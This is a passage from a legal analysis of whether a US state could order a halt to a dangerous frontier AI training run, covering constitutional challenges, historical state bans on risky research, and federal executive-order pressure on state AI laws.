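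California could put pressure on training elsewhere with less legal risk by regulating local sales, as the pork law did. It could forbid the sale in the state of any model whose developer kept training it, anywhere, after California had found an imminent catastrophic risk. Goldsmith and Volokh argue that states now have more room to regulate online products because companies can identify where their users are and treat them differently. A developer could block Californian users and continue training in Texas, which helps the law in court but limits what it can achieve.

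Blocking users doesn't work for a model whose parameters anyone can download. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that open-source developers can't realistically leave one state's market. Goldsmith and Volokh base their view partly on laws that excuse companies that make reasonable efforts to keep a forbidden product out of the state. A sales ban with that exception would answer much of the objection, but some Californians would still get the model.

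### Whether states may regulate development at all

Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They want states to punish fraud, discrimination and other harmful uses of AI within their borders, and Congress to govern the national market for models. They argue that state rules on AI development impose large costs outside the state and have doubtful benefits within it. They criticise the RAISE bill of 2025 for requiring safety procedures without evidence that they make models safer.

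A stop order is less open to that criticism because it acts on the danger directly. Perault and Ramaswamy's concern for small companies also matters less at 10^26 operations, which few small companies can afford. But their argument about costs to other states is stronger against a stop order.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes that argument more fully. Frazier (2025) told a House subcommittee that, unlike a pig, an AI model differs depending on which state's rules it is trained to meet. Laboratories cannot afford 50 training runs, so one state's rules would shape everyone's model. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier (2026) argues that more than a century of Supreme Court decisions contain an unnamed principle against this kind of state interference in national questions.

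This is a serious objection to halting a run, because Texans cannot vote out a California attorney general who delays a medical breakthrough. But Frazier infers the principle from the cases and named it himself, and a judge would have to go beyond *Ross* to adopt it. The example statute also leaves the other 49 states free to host the same run.

Bullock thinks challenges to the main state AI safety laws under the dormant Commerce Clause would probably fail, because judges are reluctant to replace a legislature's view of costs and benefits with their own. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that challengers need concrete evidence of an excessive burden, and that a patchwork of state laws isn't enough. Both works discuss laws much milder than a stop order. Part of the Harvard essay's argument is that existing laws do not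 force companies to redesign their products nationwide. A developer facing a halt could offer much better evidence of a national burden.

Even so, the distinction between use and development has little support in the case law. States regulate how factories and laboratories in their territory make things, and *Ross* allowed California to restrict pork sales based on how farmers elsewhere raised their pigs. Courts are likely to give more weight to where the training happens than to whether the state is regulating training or use.

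### Is training a form of speech?

A developer would also invoke the First Amendment, which protects creating information as well as publishing it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The developer could compare its chips to a printing press and a stop order to censorship before publication.

Cases about computer code give it only partial support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the source code of encryption software is speech because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, so the court applied a more lenient test.

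*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that courts disagree about whether software is speech but allow neutral rules about how it functions. According to the paper, the First Amendment will probably protect the development or output of language models, and policymakers should not assume otherwise.

Training looks less like speech than publishing source code does, because arithmetic on a chip does not communicate anything by itself. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop where an investigator had seen prostitution. The closure stopped book sales, but the state was acting against conduct unrelated to the books. A judge who viewed a stop order this way would uphold it without applying any special First Amendment test.

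If the judge treated training as expression, the halt would probably face intermediate scrutiny. The state would need an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the halt could not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed this test applied and unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. A temporary halt to one dangerous training run should also pass.

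The reason for the order could change that result. If an attorney general halted a run because the model might spread political misinformation, a judge would almost certainly find the order to be unlawful censorship. An order based on the model's ability to give instructions for making a pathogen is a harder case, since the danger comes through words. The state might still win, because the Supreme Court in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice even under a demanding test. The state would have a much easier case if the model's agents were breaking into hospital servers.

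### What xAI's lawsuit could change

The First Amendment may be a greater threat to the disclosure rules that help an attorney general discover a dangerous training run. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including the data's sources and whether it contains personal information. xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it is unconstitutionally vague, violates the company's free speech and takes its property, namely its trade secrets.

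Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction in March 2026. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the result of such a case can depend on which of three tests the court chooses. Strict scrutiny usually defeats a law, while the most lenient test, for factual and uncontroversial disclosures by businesses, usually saves it. Bernal chose the intermediate test for commercial speech, reasoning that the summaries probably help customers compare models.

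The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. But he saw a distinct possibility that xAI would win once the parties had developed the evidence.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in the case, which supports the lenient test because accurate information about products helps the public make informed decisions. xAI wants strict scrutiny. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court heard argument on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the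 case.

A stop order doesn't require a developer to say anything, so the outcome of the xAI case wouldn't decide whether California can halt training. But a broad ruling for xAI could make it harder to require developers to publish their own assessments of how dangerous their models are. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. For a stop order, the attorney general could ask for security logs and test scores and receive them in confidence.

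### The hearing and the evidence

A court would probably strike down the example statute because it does not provide for a hearing. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide what procedure this requires by considering how much the owner stands to lose, how likely the government is to make a mistake and how urgently it needs to act. Idle chips can cost millions of dollars a day and experts disagree about AI risk, so a developer would normally be entitled to a hearing before the halt.

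An emergency can justify acting first and holding the hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy poultry its inspectors considered rotten, and hear the owner's objections later. The federal strip-mining law is a better model for halting AI training, because it lets inspectors stop a mine as soon as they find an imminent danger to the public.

The Court upheld that power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), relying on the law's specific criteria and the owner's right to prompt review. The government had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless the owner had received a hearing. By contrast, in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court ruled for a racehorse trainer whom New York had suspended for 15 days without guaranteeing a prompt hearing afterwards.

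The attorney general's finding would also need evidence a judge could check. A sworn statement from an engineer, logs of an escape and repeated tests of the same model would be a good start. A general survey of how worried AI researchers are would be much weaker evidence.

"Imminent" needs a definition as well, or a developer could challenge the clause as too vague. As with a governor's emergency order, predicted harms are the hard case, because a developer could finish a dangerous model and have it stolen before any trial. The legislature could define a risk as imminent if the harm, or the completion of a model capable of causing it, is likely to occur before a court can hold a full hearing.

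### When a halt becomes a taking

Even a lawful order might require the state to pay compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires it when a government takes private property for public use. The state would have to pay if it took the chips for its own use, but an order not to train only restricts how the owner uses them. A judge would therefore consider the owner's economic loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

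*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) suggests that a short halt would be safe from a takings claim. The Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but suggested that judges be especially sceptical of freezes longer than a year. Chips lose value much faster than lakeside land, so an AI developer could object sooner.

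On a cluster costing $4.8 million a day, a 30-day halt would waste $144 million of computing if the chips sat idle. The loss would be smaller if the order let the developer use them to serve customers with existing models. A judge would probably not require the state to pay compensation for a month-long halt that allowed this use, but there would be a substantial risk of having to pay for a year-long order that kept the chips switched off.

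The state could also argue that nobody has a property right to endanger the public. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a state need not compensate owners for prohibiting a use that its property or nuisance law already forbade. This defence could spare the state from paying a very large sum in compensation, but the state would have to prove that the training run was a nuisance.

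### Foreign policy and national security

A developer might argue that halting an American training run would help China and interfere with the federal government's control of foreign policy. It would probably cite *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), in which the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and given the president flexibility to adjust them, and the state law undermined that flexibility.

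*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) went further, because the Court relied on presidential agreements even though no act of Congress expressly overrode the state law. California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Court struck down the requirement 5–4 because it conflicted with the president's policy of settling claims on those policies through agreements with Germany and other countries.

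Neither case fits the example statute well now. Massachusetts and California were trying to influence dealings with foreign governments or events abroad, while a stop order addresses a danger at a local data centre. The December 2025 executive order sets out a policy of American AI dominance, but a general goal is a much weaker basis for overriding state law than a sanctions act or an agreement with another country.

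Frazier argues that threats such as AI-assisted bioweapons make the regulation of frontier models exclusively federal. These threats give Congress a good reason to act, but a national interest in a subject doesn't by itself remove states' power over it. States already regulate dangerous chemicals and explosives that also matter to national security. A state would probably defeat a challenge based on Frazier's argument today. If the United States and China agreed on how to control frontier training, a developer following the agreement could make a much stronger *Garamendi* argument.

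### Federal contracts and federal land

States may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for contract workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to claim compensation for illness. The law covered only federal contract workers there, so it placed costs on the government that other employers in the state did not face.

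The example statute avoids this kind of discrimination because it applies to every developer. A neutral law can still fail if it stops the federal government from doing its work. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's ban on private detention centres because it would have prevented federal immigration authorities from using their chosen contractors. A court would very probably block a state from halting a training run that the Pentagon had ordered for a military model.

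Most cases would be less clear. A company might train a general-purpose model for its own business and later sell access to a federal agency. Halting that training run would delay the agency's purchase but wouldn't stop a federal operation. A judge would have much less reason to exempt the run, because doing so would let almost any large developer escape state law by finding one federal customer.

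A state halt may not apply to training on federal land. Congress has exclusive authority over some federal sites, where new state laws generally do not apply unless Congress allows them. On others, the government is an ordinary landowner and state law still covers private companies. In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. An attorney general would need to check a plot's legal status before issuing an order there.

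### Redrafting the statute

These changes would make the example statute easier to defend, but each would limit what it could stop:

| Drafting choice | Challenge it answers | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the order limited to equipment in the state | Reach into other states | The developer can continue on chips elsewhere |
| For training elsewhere, ban only local sales of the model, and excuse reasonable efforts to keep it out | Reach into other states | Training continues, and some residents still get the model |
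| Base the finding on dangerous capabilities and conduct, never on opinions | First Amendment | No halt over propaganda or political persuasion |
| Collect logs and test results in confidence | First Amendment and trade secrets | The public learns less about the danger |
| Require a ruling on temporary relief within 5 days, and end the order after 30 unless a judge extends it | Due process and takings | The attorney general must prove a difficult case quickly |
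| Let the developer use its chips for other work and keep its saved copies | Takings | The developer can resume training sooner |
| Exempt a run only if a federal contract requires that particular run | Federal immunity | The state cannot stop some military models |

The prompt hearing should come first, because the statute would probably fail without it. Even with the 30-day limit, a halt would delay a run considerably. If the attorney general stopped a 29-day run on its third day and a judge then refused to extend the order, the developer would finish about a month late.

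A legislature that also wants the sales ban should put it in a separate section and state that each section remains valid if a court strikes down the other. A judge who rejected the sales ban as California's attempt to influence training in Texas could then leave the attorney general's power over Californian data centres in force.

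## Precedents for states and cities stopping dangerous work

No state has ordered a halt to an AI training run, but states and cities have halted other work that people feared, including genetic experiments, nerve-agent tests and uranium mining. Some of these bans survived in court and others failed, depending largely on whether a federal agency already regulated the danger, what purpose the state declared, and whether the ban targeted the federal government's own work.

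| Place and years | What the ban covered | Power used | Federal interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | Riskier recombinant DNA research | Voluntary moratorium, then a city ordinance | Safety guidelines for federally funded research | No court ruling; research resumed under city rules |
| Cambridge, 1984–85 | Testing five chemical warfare agents | City health regulation | A Defense Department contract | Upheld |
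| California, 1976–83 | New nuclear power plants | State approval of power plants | Federal control of nuclear safety | Upheld |
| Virginia, 1982–2019 | Uranium mining | State mining law | Federal control of later processing | Upheld |
| Oakland, California, 1988–90 | Nuclear weapons work and reactors | Ordinance passed by voters | National defence and nuclear safety | Almost entirely struck down |
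| Florida, 2023 | Research likely to create more dangerous pathogens | State public health law | Federal research funding and rules on pathogens | No known challenge |

### Two bans in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that a new organism might escape and spread disease. That July, the Cambridge city council called a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. The moratorium relied on the good faith of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and both complied.

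A review board of local residents studied the research for about four months and recommended allowing it with precautions. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made federal safety guidelines binding throughout the city, added some local rules and banned the most dangerous class of experiment. The National Institutes of Health had written the guidelines for research it funded, so no general federal safety law blocked the ordinance. Congress considered regulating the research, and possibly limiting local rules, but passed no law.

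Since no court ruled on the moratorium, a state could not cite it as legal authority. It is more useful as a model for ending a halt. Cambridge gave a board a specific question to answer and let the research resume about seven months after the halt began. The example statute sets out when the attorney general is to stop a run, but not what the developer must show to restart it. A legislature could add restart conditions, though it shouldn't count on voluntary compliance from companies racing each other.

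Eight years later, Cambridge stopped research for the U.S. Defense Department. Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, was testing small amounts of nerve and blister agents close to homes and shops. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nerve-gas testing in Cambridge* reported that the news surprised city councillors, who all voted to ban the research until a committee could study the risks. In March 1984 the city's health commissioner prohibited anyone from testing, storing, transporting or disposing of five such agents in Cambridge.

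The firm sued and lost in the state's highest court. The court said in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985, Justia) that no federal law required this research to take place in Cambridge or encouraged private firms to do it. The Defense Department could use another town or a military base. The firm could not obey both the ban and its contract, but the court held that a contract with a federal department is not federal law and cannot override a city's health rules.

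A state could defend the example statute in much the same way, because no federal law specifies where a developer must train. The ruling would even help the state against a developer with a Pentagon contract, although federal courts in California would have to follow *GEO Group v. Newsom*, which gave federal contractors much more protection.

Arthur D. Little also warned that other towns would copy Cambridge and seriously hinder the military's research. The court found this too hypothetical, since only one other city had considered the problem. An AI developer could make this argument more convincingly, because New York and Illinois adopted much of California's frontier law within a year.

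Cambridge needed little evidence of danger to defend its ban. Its scientific committee thought an accidental release "unlikely but not impossible", and neither of the city's two studies gave a numerical probability. The court upheld the ban because the need for it was at least "fairly debatable". By contrast, a state bringing a nuisance suit usually has to prove that the harm is highly probable. A legislature worried about unlikely catastrophes might therefore do better with a general rule against certain training runs than with a power to sue.

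A general rule can also remove the need for a prior hearing. The court held that Cambridge did not have to give the firm a hearing because the ban covered every laboratory in the city, even though only one was doing such work. An order under the example statute would name a particular developer, so the state would still have to offer a hearing.

Other courts might demand more evidence. Justice Lynch, dissenting, objected that the city had commissioned its studies only after imposing the ban, and that the studies ignored the firm's promise to use smaller quantities. The firm had spent about $1 million on its laboratory. A judge might well share Lynch's concerns if a halt cost an AI developer $100 million.

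The city also took more than 16 months to win, and court orders prevented it from enforcing the ban for most of that time. A developer could finish seventeen consecutive 29-day training runs in the same period.

### When a federal agency already regulates safety

The nuclear cases are the best guide to what would happen if Congress took charge of AI safety. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors under federal licences. Courts have read it as reserving all regulation of radiation safety at reactors to the federal government, so states cannot set their own safety rules.

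Cities had no more authority over nuclear reactors than states did. In 1978 a federal judge struck down New York City's permit requirement in a case about a small research reactor at Columbia University. *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes this ruling and a similar one against California as broad readings of federal law that left states and cities a limited role.

A California law barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven method of permanently disposing of high-level waste. Two utilities persuaded the trial judge to strike it down, but they lost on appeal. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. et al. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the moratorium could stand.

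The Court held that Congress had left states their traditional authority over whether a power plant was needed and what it would cost. California argued that without permanent disposal, a plant could run out of room for its waste and have to close, which would make nuclear power a poor investment. The Court accepted this economic purpose but rejected the state's broader claim that it could ban new plants until satisfied that they were safe.

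California's purpose was open to doubt, because waste that could force a plant to close could also leak. The justices chose not to look for a hidden motive, because they thought a legislature's motives were hard to establish and California could have refused individual plants on economic grounds anyway. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have let a state ban new plants even out of fear of an accident.

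Vermont was less successful when it tried to close a working reactor, Vermont Yankee. It passed a law requiring the legislature's approval for the plant to keep running, and defended it on economic grounds. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2013 after reviewing records in which legislators worried about radiation and discussed finding another word for "safety".

If Congress gave a federal agency full control over the safety of frontier training, the example statute would almost certainly be preempted. The attorney general must find a catastrophic risk before ordering a halt, so the statute's purpose is plainly safety. Adding an economic purpose, such as sparing the state the cost of a disaster, would probably not save it. The state could still refuse a data centre on economic grounds, such as higher electricity bills for residents.

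Lawsuits for damages might remain possible even under full federal control. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court let the family of a worker contaminated with plutonium seek punitive damages under Oklahoma law. Such suits could compensate victims and make developers more careful, but they would not stop a training run in progress.

No federal agency has that kind of control over frontier training today, so a state doesn't need to disguise a safety purpose. Declaring one helps the state in the balancing test under the dormant Commerce Clause, but it would count against the state if Congress later reserved AI safety for a federal agency.

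### Whether a state's motives matter

Congress might regulate only part of the process, for example by requiring a federal licence to release a frontier model without regulating training. The closest precedent is *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), about Virginia's ban on uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine the country's largest known deposit argued that the state's real concern was the later milling of the ore and storage of the radioactive waste. The federal government regulates the safety of those steps but not mining on private land. For its motion to dismiss the case, Virginia accepted the company's account of the state's motives.

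Virginia won *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) 6–3, but no opinion had majority support (Justia). Justice Gorsuch wrote for three justices that whether a state law enters a federal field generally depends on what the state did, not why. Justice Ginsburg, also writing for three, thought this went further than the case required. In her view, Congress had left mining on private land to the states, so Virginia's reasons were irrelevant. California's reasons had mattered in 1983 because the federal government closely regulated reactor construction.

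Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices dissented. Roberts argued that a state should not be able to use its power over mining to control milling. He warned, in the full opinions on FindLaw, that a state could otherwise drive out a nuclear site by restricting its police and fire services, as Utah had tried to do. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* concluded that it remained unsettled what role a state's purpose should play.

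If a federal law covered only the release of models, a state halt to training would resemble Virginia's mining ban and would probably survive a field preemption challenge, even if the attorney general was mainly worried about what the model would do after release. But if the law also regulated the safety of training, a judge would probably follow the California case and hold the halt preempted because of the safety finding. A legislator assessing a federal proposal, such as the emergency power now before Congress, should therefore check which stages it covers.

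An express preemption clause would leave a state less room to act. Federal law bars states from adding to its rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California tried to stop slaughterhouses from processing pigs that could not walk, partly by banning sales of the meat. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the sales ban too, because a state could otherwise evade the federal law by framing any slaughterhouse rule as a ban on sales.

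The proposed ban on local sales of a model whose developer ignored a state's warning would have the same weakness. If Congress expressly barred states from regulating training, a developer would argue that the sales ban in effect regulated training, and would probably win.

### Bans aimed at the federal government

Oakland voters approved one of the country's broadest nuclear-free zones in November 1988, with 57 per cent in favour. The ordinance banned nuclear weapons work and reactors in the city, restricted the transport of radioactive material, and limited city contracts with weapons makers. It applied to federal agencies as well as private companies. Oakland was close to several naval bases, and the Navy moved nuclear material through the city.

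The Justice Department sued Oakland in 1989 over its nuclear-free zone ordinance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oakland Set for Showdown With Washington Over Nuclear-Free Zone*, this was the first federal challenge to such an ordinance, and it could have affected more than 150 other nuclear-free zones. In August 1990 a federal judge blocked nearly all of the ordinance, calling it "so comprehensive, so complete, so all-encompassing" that it had to conflict with federal authority. He held that it interfered with national defence and that federal laws on atomic energy and the transport of hazardous materials preempted parts of it.

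The judge distinguished the nerve-agent case by describing Cambridge's ban as a fairly narrow health measure, whereas he thought Oakland wanted to change national nuclear policy. In *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*, Nevins criticises the ruling for barely explaining why the ordinance counted as safety regulation, and suggests that another court might uphold an equally broad one. That seems optimistic, since Oakland's ordinance tried to bind the armed forces. Still, the ruling is only an unpublished trial court opinion, and the city did not appeal.

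Some of the policy survived. Oakland Wiki's *Measure T* says the city council reaffirmed the ordinance in 1992 as far as the law allowed, and that in 2013 a contractor chosen for a city surveillance project turned out to be violating it. A state that cannot stop a training run might likewise refuse to buy the developer's products, but the Oakland judge also struck down most of the limits on city contracts.

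A much narrower law can also be invalid if it targets federal work. California passed special cleanup rules for the Santa Susana laboratory, a former nuclear and rocket research site near Los Angeles. A federal appeals court struck them down under intergovernmental immunity, the same rule that invalidated the Hanford compensation law (summarised in Justia's *The Boeing Co. v. Raphael*, 2014).

The example statute is much closer to Cambridge's ban than to Oakland's, because it halts a particular run for being dangerous, whoever the customer is. If legislators wrote into the statute that they opposed military AI, or covered only runs for the Pentagon, a judge would have good reason to treat the halt as an attempt to change defence policy.

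The location of the chips might also matter. The Massachusetts court noted that Cambridge was not uniquely suited to nerve-agent research, whereas Oakland's ordinance affected nearby bases that served the Pacific fleet. If a state hosted the only available data centre large enough for a military model, the work could not simply move elsewhere, and the federal government would have a stronger objection to a halt than it had in Cambridge.

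### Florida's ban on making pathogens more dangerous

Florida passed the most recent law of this kind in 2023. It prohibits research that is reasonably likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This is a microbe that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent, and that could spread widely and cause serious illness or death. The term excludes pathogens found in nature. The state health department can seek an injunction to enforce the ban.

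There is no known court challenge to the law, possibly because few laboratories in Florida did such work. Federal rules govern the handling of certain dangerous pathogens, but the federal government has controlled experiments to enhance them mainly through conditions on its funding. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous research of this type. Federal and state policy both aim to limit this research, so a researcher would have difficulty arguing that Florida's law obstructs a federal aim.

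Florida's ban depends on what the research is likely to create, so the state does not have to show an imminent danger. A legislature could ban certain AI training runs in the same way, for example by prohibiting training reasonably likely to produce a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon.

A prohibition based on likely results would be harder to apply to AI training than to virology. A virologist who sets out to make a virus more transmissible knows the purpose of the experiment, but a developer usually trains a general-purpose model to be better at many things and discovers some of its abilities afterwards. The prohibition could therefore be too vague unless it named the tests and scores that would trigger it.

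### Why a training run is harder to contain

A state that blocked uranium mining or a nuclear plant could be fairly sure that the work would not happen within its borders or quickly restart next door, because ore deposits can't be moved and the California utilities needed 12 to 14 years to plan a nuclear plant. Halting an AI training run gives a state less assurance, because the run can resume from a saved copy wherever there are enough chips.

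A state's ban is easier to defend in court when the work can move elsewhere. The Massachusetts judges upheld the nerve-agent ban partly for this reason, and the example statute also leaves developers free to train in other states. But moving AI training out of state protects residents less than moving nerve-agent research does. If Arthur D. Little had moved its tests to a distant military base, an accident there would not have poisoned anyone in Cambridge, whereas a model that finishes training in Texas can still attack a hospital in California.

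## Federal pressure by executive order and lawsuit

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, withhold grants from some states with such laws, and look for federal rules that could override those laws. The order has not itself overridden any state law, and the agencies were late in carrying out much of it.

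### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order instructs federal officials but does not bind states, because the Constitution places federal statutes and treaties, but not a president's policies, above state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts reconsider a death sentence, even to comply with an international court's judgment. Bullock therefore writes that Trump's order does not and could not preempt any state AI law.

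A president can still pressure a state. Federal lawyers can ask a judge to strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and agencies can attach conditions to grants where Congress allows it. Some agencies can also write regulations that override state law, but only on subjects Congress has assigned to them. Trump tries all three methods in his order.

The text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns these tasks:

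| Task | Deadline | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create an AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed; apparently still unpublished in September |
| Commerce Department: bar states on that list from leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Postponed; states still waiting on September 30 |
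| All agencies: consider similar conditions on discretionary grants | None | No sign by June that any agency had withheld money |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI output | March 11, 2026 | Missed; still missing on April 24 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Deadline apparently not yet running |
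| White House advisers: recommend legislation to Congress | None | Framework released in March 2026 |

### The task force and the missing list

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a one-page memo from the Attorney General, gives the task force a single job, challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

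Bullock expects the task force to find few good targets. He doubts the Commerce Clause argument and sees hardly any federal AI regulations that could preempt state laws. He adds that a company burdened by a preempted law could sue without the government's help. A federal lawsuit would still matter to a developer that did not want a public fight with its home state.

The Commerce Department's list was supposed to guide the task force. The list must at least include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information unconstitutionally. A stop order does neither, but the department may list any law it considers onerous. It would very probably list a law that lets a state halt frontier training, since the president's policy calls for "minimally burdensome" regulation.

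The department missed its March deadline and had still not published the list when Axios ran *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) on April 24. It apparently had not published the list by September either, since its broadband agency had still not said which states would lose money because of their AI laws. No later publication is known.

A leaked draft of the order had criticised California's SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. The signed version names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock took this as a small concession to people worried about AI safety. He had considered it "virtually certain" that the administration would target SB 53, and after the change he considered it "merely probable".

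No lawsuit challenging SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 is publicly known. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described all three as enacted law. The New York act and most of the Illinois act have yet to take effect, so a challenger may be waiting.

### Broadband grants

The order's most specific financial threat is to funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion. The Trump administration changed the program's rules in 2025 to make construction cheaper, and about $21 billion is left over. States hope to spend this "non-deployment" money on purposes other than building networks. Under the order, a state with a listed AI law would lose its share "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

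That qualification may protect much of the money, because Congress set a formula for dividing the funds and did not make AI policy a condition. The order tries to connect the two by claiming that conflicting state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI services that depend on them. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and it seems far-fetched for a stop order, since halting a training run in California would not prevent anyone from laying cable there.

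States have won a similar case against the Department of Transportation, which tried to make its grants conditional on states helping to enforce immigration law. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island found that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

A broadband case would be harder for states to win. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the statute that normally lets courts overturn arbitrary agency action. In suits under the BEAD statute, a court can overturn a decision only for something like fraud, corruption or misconduct. States would have to persuade a judge that these limits do not apply when the agency acts outside its powers. Bullock considers that argument plausible but uncertain.

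No court has had to decide, because the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, has kept postponing its guidance on the leftover money. It announced the first delay on March 6, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators he hoped to finish within two months. In a letter published by Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026), House members called the delay unlawful because the statute requires NTIA to approve each state's whole plan, including its non-deployment spending.

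In September, NTIA directed some of the $21 billion to another round of broadband construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that the round could take nine months and guidance on other uses, including the rule on AI laws, would come later. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) quoted an agency spokesperson as saying NTIA first needed a better idea of what the new round would cost. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the guidance on September 30.

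No state is known to have lost a grant because of its AI law. The delay affects every state that expected non-deployment money, whether or not it regulates AI. Illinois and California waited longest for approval of their main construction plans, and Governor Pritzker complained in a letter to Lutnick that the treatment seemed "unusual and targeted", the Daily Herald reported. NTIA has since approved both plans. Illinois's approval came last, according to *All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals* (Quinlan, 2026), and arrived within eight weeks of Pritzker signing SB 315.

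California's experience suggests how a state might respond to a funding condition on AI. Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* that the state agreed in November to take $1.4 billion while challenging conditions that would stop it from enforcing its laws on net neutrality and broadband prices. The federal government originally allotted California about $1.86 billion, so perhaps $460 million remains at stake. That amount is a weak reason for a state that spends more than $300 billion a year to give up a power over catastrophic risk.

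The threat could work better against small states with large rural populations. Bullock quotes two conservative policy analysts, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argue that these states need the money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it. Some of these small states also have the cheap land and power needed for data centres, so the order might discourage stop-order laws in states where developers will train models.

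Other grants could add much more pressure. Washington gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and more than a quarter of it is discretionary, meaning that agencies have some choice over who receives it. The order directs agencies to determine whether they can require a state, as a condition of a grant, to drop its AI law or sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. The answer depends on the statute that authorizes each grant, so a state could win a case about one program and lose one about another.

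### The FCC and the FTC

The FCC is to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, has said the commission was looking at whether the Communications Act gives it power over AI. Bullock objects that the act covers telecommunications services and that AI is not one. He cites Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but considers the FCC "highly unlikely" to succeed.

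If the FCC did succeed, its standard would threaten disclosure laws such as SB 53 more than it would threaten a stop order. The example statute would remain valid, but the attorney general might no longer receive the incident reports that would justify using it.

The FTC's task rests on the administration's newer theory that, because federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, a state cannot make a company change a model's truthful answers. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used this ban on deception to override a state's civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement also cannot normally preempt state law by itself. In any case, an order to stop training does not require a model to give false answers.

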